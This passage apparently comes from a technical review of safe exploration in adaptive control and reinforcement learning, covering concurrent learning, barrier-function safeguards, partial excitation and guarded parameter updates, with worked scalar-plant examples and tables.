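This argument requires a higher uncertainty threshold over longer horizons because small errors can grow. Suppose there is no process noise, prediction errors grow by up to 20% per step, and the uncertainty changes by at most one unit per unit of state. To guarantee data with an uncertainty of at least 0.01, a planner with a horizon of 10 steps must look for an uncertainty of about 0.27. With 20 steps, the threshold rises to about 1.9. Process noise raises the threshold further, so the argument can't guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model of a noisy plant.

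A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as the task requires. It compares the highest reward that any plausible model allows with a reward that a safe policy can guarantee. If the gap is small enough, it stops exploring. Otherwise, it adds a minimum-uncertainty constraint to the plan.

The planner may be unable to satisfy that constraint from the current state, so it includes a slack variable that relaxes the constraint in return for a large penalty. If it has to use the slack, it returns the plant to the safe set and searches again with the full constraint. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this second search has a solution unless the algorithm has already met its stopping condition. Normally the plant doesn't have to return, because the algorithm keeps a safe return path available and replans as soon as it has useful data. The researchers demonstrated the method on car racing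 and drone navigation.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also make exploration a constraint, but for learning in episodes. The policy follows the trajectory that maximises reward unless that trajectory would provide too little information. They argue that ActSafe's separate exploration stage can reduce early reward and that the usual alternative, adding an exploration bonus to the reward, requires careful tuning.

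Vignola and colleagues check safety on a finite sample of plausible models instead of searching for the worst one. Their guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real plant. For 95% confidence, that means drawing about 1,200 models for a plant with two state variables and 490,000 for one with four. These figures use illustrative values of 2 for the bound on the model error and 1 for the term that measures how hard it is to draw a close model. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models worked in practice, including on a physical robot, but the guarantee doesn't cover such small samples.

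Directed methods can handle nonlinear plants for which the linear designs have no guarantee, but they need more prior knowledge. The designer must supply an initial safe policy or safe set, a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. The linear designs need bounded noise and rough estimates with known error limits. Random noise is therefore hard to improve on for a linear plant when the controller can leave enough margin within the safety limits. It needs no search for informative trajectories, and its estimation error already falls as 1/√T.

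## Can a controller learn with little physical excitation?

Even a safe experiment has to move the plant, and a safety filter may allow only a little movement. A learner needs less new movement if it reuses old data, generates extra data from a model, or leaves unchanged whatever the data don't determine.

### Concurrent learning

An ordinary adaptive law uses each measurement once and discards it. Concurrent learning keeps a small set of past measurements, called a history stack, and uses all of them in every update. If the stack holds regressors φᵢ and the next states yᵢ that followed them, the update for the scalar plant is

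θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + γφ(t)[x(t+1) − φ(t)ᵀθ̂(t)] + γ Σ φᵢ[yᵢ − φᵢᵀθ̂(t)]

where γ is the step size. The first correction comes from the newest measurement and vanishes when the plant is at rest. The sum continues to correct the estimates.

*Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* (2010) showed that the tracking and parameter errors converge exponentially if the stored data are linearly independent. This condition is equivalent to the information matrix of the stored data, S = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ, having a positive smallest eigenvalue. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (2013) notes that a controller can check this while it runs, because S depends only on past data. No finite record can confirm persistent excitation, because that condition must also hold over every future time window.

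Suppose the scalar plant has run for one step from x = 1 with each of two gains, 0.7 and 0.2. The stored regressors are (1, −0.7) and (1, −0.2), and the smallest eigenvalue of S is 0.10. With γ = 0.4, each update removes about 4% of the error in the weakest direction, so that error falls to a tenth of its initial value after 55 updates, even if the plant never moves again. With gains of 0.7 and 0.6, the smallest eigenvalue is only 0.0035, and the same reduction takes about 1,640 updates.

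The stored data also change the stability proof. In the standard tracking proof, the total error falls at a rate that depends only on the tracking error. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition* that a full-rank stack of stored data adds a term to that rate proportional to the squared parameter error, so both errors must go to zero.

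### Choosing what to remember

The rate of convergence is proportional to the smallest singular value of the stored data. *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning* (Chowdhary and Johnson) therefore selects points that raise this value, and reports better tracking than an earlier rule that stored any sufficiently different point. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) replaces a stored point only if the exchange raises the smallest eigenvalue by a set fraction. If the stored points are those from gains of 0.7 and 0.6, replacing the second with the one from a gain of 0.2 raises the smallest eigenvalue 29-fold.

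In continuous time, the basic method needs the rate of change of the state, which sensors often don't measure. *Integral Concurrent Learning* (2015) removes this requirement. In Satharasi and colleagues' formulation, the learner integrates the plant's equation over a short window and compares the result with the change in the state.

The controller still needs initial data. *Concurrent Learning Based Adaptive Control of Euler Lagrange Systems with Guaranteed Parameter Convergence* (Zergeroglu, Tatlicioglu and Obuz, 2022) builds the regressor for mechanical systems such as robot arms from the desired trajectory instead of the measured one. The designer can then fill the stack in advance if the desired trajectory is varied enough.

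Reusing a measurement doesn't average out its error. In the earlier example with gains of 0.7 and 0.2, the error of up to 0.04 in b̂ would remain no matter how many updates followed. Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017), in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, discard stored data that may contain large errors from the start of a run. They prove that the errors go to zero under persistent excitation, but only that they stay bounded when the excitation is finite.

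### Old data about a changed plant

A history stack is least reliable when the plant changes. Suppose b doubles while the scalar plant runs under its LQR gain of 0.79, and the stack still holds the points from gains of 0.7 and 0.2. If the state stays near 0.1, new regressors are too small to raise the smallest eigenvalue, so the replacement rule rejects them and the stack continues to pull the estimates towards the old plant.

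If a disturbance takes the state to 1, the new point can replace the one from a gain of 0.7 and raise the eigenvalue from 0.10 to 0.14. But the stack then combines one equation from the old plant (1.2, 1) with one from the new plant (1.2, 2). The estimates that satisfy both equations are (1.47, 2.34), which match neither plant.

De La Torre, Chowdhary and Johnson (2013), in *Concurrent learning adaptive control for linear switched systems*, study plants that switch between linear modes and show that, after a switch, the recorded data eventually meet the independence condition again. Lee, Shin and Tsourdos (2019), in *Concurrent learning adaptive control with directional forgetting*, discount old information by direction so the learner can track parameters that change over time. Neither approach can detect a change that doesn't affect the measurements.

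### Evaluating the critic at unvisited states

A critic can reuse stored transitions too, because the plant's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. *Model-Free Incremental Adaptive Dynamic Programming Based Approximate Robust Optimal Regulation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic this way and proves that its weights converge.

With a model, the critic can also learn from states the plant never visits, through a method called Bellman-error extrapolation. The Bellman error is the amount by which the critic's estimates fail to satisfy the Bellman equation. Computing it requires only a state, an action, their cost and a prediction of how the state will change, so the learner can evaluate it anywhere the model applies.

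When the scalar plant runs under u = −0.7x without disturbance, the data give only one equation for the critic's three coefficients. If the learner has the true model, it can compute the outcomes of the pairs (x, u) = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These outcomes give three equations, which determine the correct critic, 3.86x² + 4.77xu + 2.99u².

The model (0.5, 0) fits the same undisturbed data, and with it those three pairs also give three independent equations. Their solution is 1.50x² + u², the false critic that gave u = 0, under which the plant diverged. With extrapolation, excitation is therefore needed to learn the model instead of the critic. A wrong model can still produce computed data with a high eigenvalue.

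### Safe learning with barrier functions

In *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Cohen and Belta (2020) used extrapolation instead of an exploration signal, which degrades performance and could compromise safety. They assumed a fully known plant and put a barrier term in the cost, so safety depended on the learned value function.

*Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2023) separates safety from learning. The plant receives the learned action plus a safeguarding term, which pushes the plant away from the boundary of the safe set and grows without limit as the plant approaches it. Projection in the update rule keeps the estimates within fixed bounds, so the learned action stays bounded and the safeguarding term outweighs it close enough to the boundary. The safety proof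 doesn't require the critic to converge, but it assumes that the input directly affects the barrier function near the boundary and that the actuators have no limits.

The safeguard distorts the data the critic receives from the real trajectory. Near a limit, the measured cost and motion include the effect of the safeguard, so the Bellman error can be large even when the critic's weights are correct. Cohen and Belta therefore use the learned policy without the safeguard at the extrapolated states. Exploring these states cannot damage the plant because it is done only in calculation.

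The convergence proof requires only one of three excitation conditions: persistent excitation along the real trajectory, persistent excitation along the extrapolated ones, or enough extrapolated points at every moment to make their information matrix positive definite. More points make the last condition easier to meet, but a grid with ten values per state variable needs 100 points for two variables and a million for six. The proof also requires the learning gains to meet conditions that a designer cannot check in advance.

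Cohen and Belta simulated a nonlinear plant with two states and three unknown parameters, using one extrapolated point per time step. With the safeguard, the plant reached its target without leaving the safe set. Without it, the learned policy left the safe set several times. A version with the barrier term in the cost function also left the safe set at first, because the plant reached the boundary before the policy had converged, but it became safe later.

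Satharasi and colleagues return to putting safety inside the learning problem. They add a barrier state to the plant's states that becomes infinite at the safety limit, and they penalise it in the cost. Integral concurrent learning estimates the plant's parameters, and the critic learns from 100 fixed extrapolated points. No separate safeguard overrides the learned action, so the real trajectory reflects the policy the critic is evaluating.

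This approach no longer keeps safety separate from learning. The proof that the plant stays safe requires a full-rank stack, sufficiently varied extrapolated points and small enough initial errors. The proof assumes the stack has full rank from the start, so it doesn't cover the period when the controller is still filling it. In an obstacle-avoidance simulation, the parameter errors converged and the plant passed closer to the obstacle than it did under a barrier-function method.

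Both the 2023 and 2026 methods assume that the designer knows how the input affects the plant. The rest of the dynamics must be a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown constant weights. Cohen and Belta allow a bounded error in this description, while Satharasi and colleagues assume it is exact and also need a bound on the size of the weights. On the scalar plant, the designer would know b, and undisturbed feedback would then be enough to identify a. The line of indistinguishable models therefore does not arise for either method.

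### Learning only in the excited directions

Without that knowledge, a learner can still correct the part of its estimate that the data determine. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines partial persistent excitation as data that steadily provide information in some directions and none in the others. The paper's estimator identifies the excited directions, fits the data there by least squares and keeps the designer's initial estimate elsewhere.

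Under u = −0.7x, the excited direction on the scalar plant is (1, −0.7). From an initial estimate (â₀, b̂₀), the noise-free correction is

(â, b̂) = (â₀, b̂₀) + [(0.5 − â₀ + 0.7b̂₀)/1.49] × (1, −0.7)

This moves the estimate by the shortest path to the line â − 0.7b̂ = 0.5 and leaves its position along the line unchanged. The table shows the LQR gain for the corrected model and that gain's effect on the real plant.

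| Initial estimate | Corrected estimate | LQR gain | Real plant under that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | (1.04, 0.77) | 0.73 | x falls to 47% at each step |
| (2, 2) | (1.93, 2.05) | 0.83 | x falls to 37% at each step |
| (0, 0) | (0.34, −0.23) | −0.08 | x grows by 28% at each step |

All three corrected models fit the data perfectly. Starting the estimates from zero, a common default, gives b̂ the wrong sign, and redesigning the controller with that b̂ destabilises the plant. The new gain excites the other direction, so the learner can then find the true values, but only after the state has started to grow.

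Shen and colleagues prove a stronger result for plants where the effect of the input is known. The state and the excited part of the parameter error go to zero without any excitation condition, while the unexcited part stays unchanged. The controller still works despite this remaining error because the error has never affected the plant's motion. If the plant later moves in a new direction, that direction becomes excited and the update corrects the error in it.

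The method accumulates all the information it receives, since a threshold for storing data could exclude weak but new signals. It forgets old information only in directions where it already has plenty. It therefore keeps information about a direction excited only once, which helps if the parameters are constant but preserves outdated information if they change.

Cao and colleagues tested their estimator on a simulated plant with six unknown coefficients. With one sinusoid, the estimator obtained two independent equations relating the coefficients, and with three it identified all six to within 0.04. Their method guarantees bounded estimates under noise even when some directions lack excitation, unlike standard recursive least squares with forgetting.

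Noise can also make an unexcited direction look excited. If the recorded states and inputs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, they add about 0.1 to the smallest eigenvalue over 1,000 steps. That is as much as the stack from gains of 0.7 and 0.2 provided, but the errors contain no information about the plant. Cao and colleagues treat very small singular values as zero, and acknowledge that strong noise can make excited and unexcited directions impossible to tell apart.

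They also let several estimators share what they learn. For example, two copies of the scalar plant, one with a gain of 0.7 and the other with a gain of 0.2, would together provide enough data to identify a and b without exploration noise.

### Guarded updates

A designer can also restrict updates when the data contain too little information. The first step is to monitor the smallest eigenvalue λ of the information matrix, computed from executed actions so that it excludes exploration noise the safety filter removed. The threshold for restricting updates should depend on the size of the disturbances. With process noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard error of the estimate in the least excited direction is 0.1/√λ, or about 0.3 when λ is 0.1 and 0.03 when λ is 10.

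Freezing the policy when λ is low prevents the learner from redesigning it based on an arbitrary model. Under u = −0.7x, freezing would have stopped the earlier deadbeat learner from switching to a gain of −0.3. But adaptation stops completely, and a fixed gain produces no new variation, so the policy can stay frozen until a set-point change or deliberate noise raises λ.

A less drastic option is to limit the change in gain, for example to 0.05 per update. The same learner then moves from 0.7 to 0.65, and the real plant still shrinks the state to 55% of its previous value at each step. The small change also provides a second equation. If the two observed ratios x(t+1)/x(t) are each off by up to 0.01, the error in b̂ is at most 0.4, which is small enough to establish that b is positive. The learner then needs 11 more updates, instead of one, to reach the deadbeat gain of 1.2. A limit of 0.01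 would be too strict, because the error in b̂ could be as large as 2 after one change.

Regularisation pulls the estimates towards a prior value and prevents them from drifting in directions without data. If the penalty has weight ρ, the estimate keeps a fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of the prior's error in a direction with information λ. With ρ = 0.1, the estimate keeps about 1% of the error when λ is 10 and 50% when λ is 0.1, so learning is slowest in the directions with the least information. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive systems without persistent excitation burst even with a common form of regularisation.

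Cohen and Belta's actor update contains two such pulls, one towards the critic's weights and one towards zero. With the gains in their simulation and the other terms ignored, the actor's weights would settle at 91% of the critic's. Satharasi and colleagues use a stronger pull towards zero, which would lower this to 67%. The pulls keep the actor from changing too freely, but they also bias the policy.

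A dead zone skips the update when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. In the earlier burst cycle, which had a constant disturbance of 0.05, skipping updates whenever the next state is within ±0.06 would stop the drift from the start. The dead zone also hides small changes in the plant. If *a* increased from 1.2 to 1.3, the state would settle at 0.056, inside the dead zone, and the controller would not adapt. If the disturbance exceeded the dead zone, the drift could return.

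Resetting or capping the covariance P prevents estimator wind-up. In the earlier example with 400 quiet steps, capping P at 10 times its initial value would have limited the gain to 1.42 instead of 3.12. The cap also limits the estimator's response to a real change in the plant.

In least squares without forgetting, P instead becomes very small, so adaptation slows. If the plant changes after 10,000 steps of similar data, it takes about another 10,000 steps for the new data to have equal weight. Resetting P to a larger value restores fast adaptation, but it discards the confidence gained from the whole record and makes the next estimates noisier.

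### Memory, a model or restraint

These methods use different substitutes for fresh data, so they fail differently when the plant changes. Suppose the scalar plant has unit process noise and no exploration noise, and b changes from 1 to either 2 or 0.5. The memory learner uses only its old full-rank stack and keeps the gain at 0.79. The model learner holds b at 1, changes its estimate of a to account for the new behavior, and redesigns its controller once. The restrained learner keeps its initial gain of 0.7 throughout because it never had enough information to improve it.

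| Controller | Average cost before the change | After b doubles | After b halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the actual plant | 1.95 | 1.30 | 3.81 |
| Memory | 1.95 | 1.92 | 4.59 |
| Model with b assumed to be 1 | 1.95 | 2.63 | 3.81 |
| Restraint | 1.99 | 1.55 | 5.37 |

Restraint comes closest to the best cost when b doubles, but only because its lower gain happens to suit the new plant better. When b halves, the model learner almost matches the best controller, even though it has changed the wrong parameter. Any of these learners could estimate the new a and b if it discarded its old data and added exploration noise for a short period.
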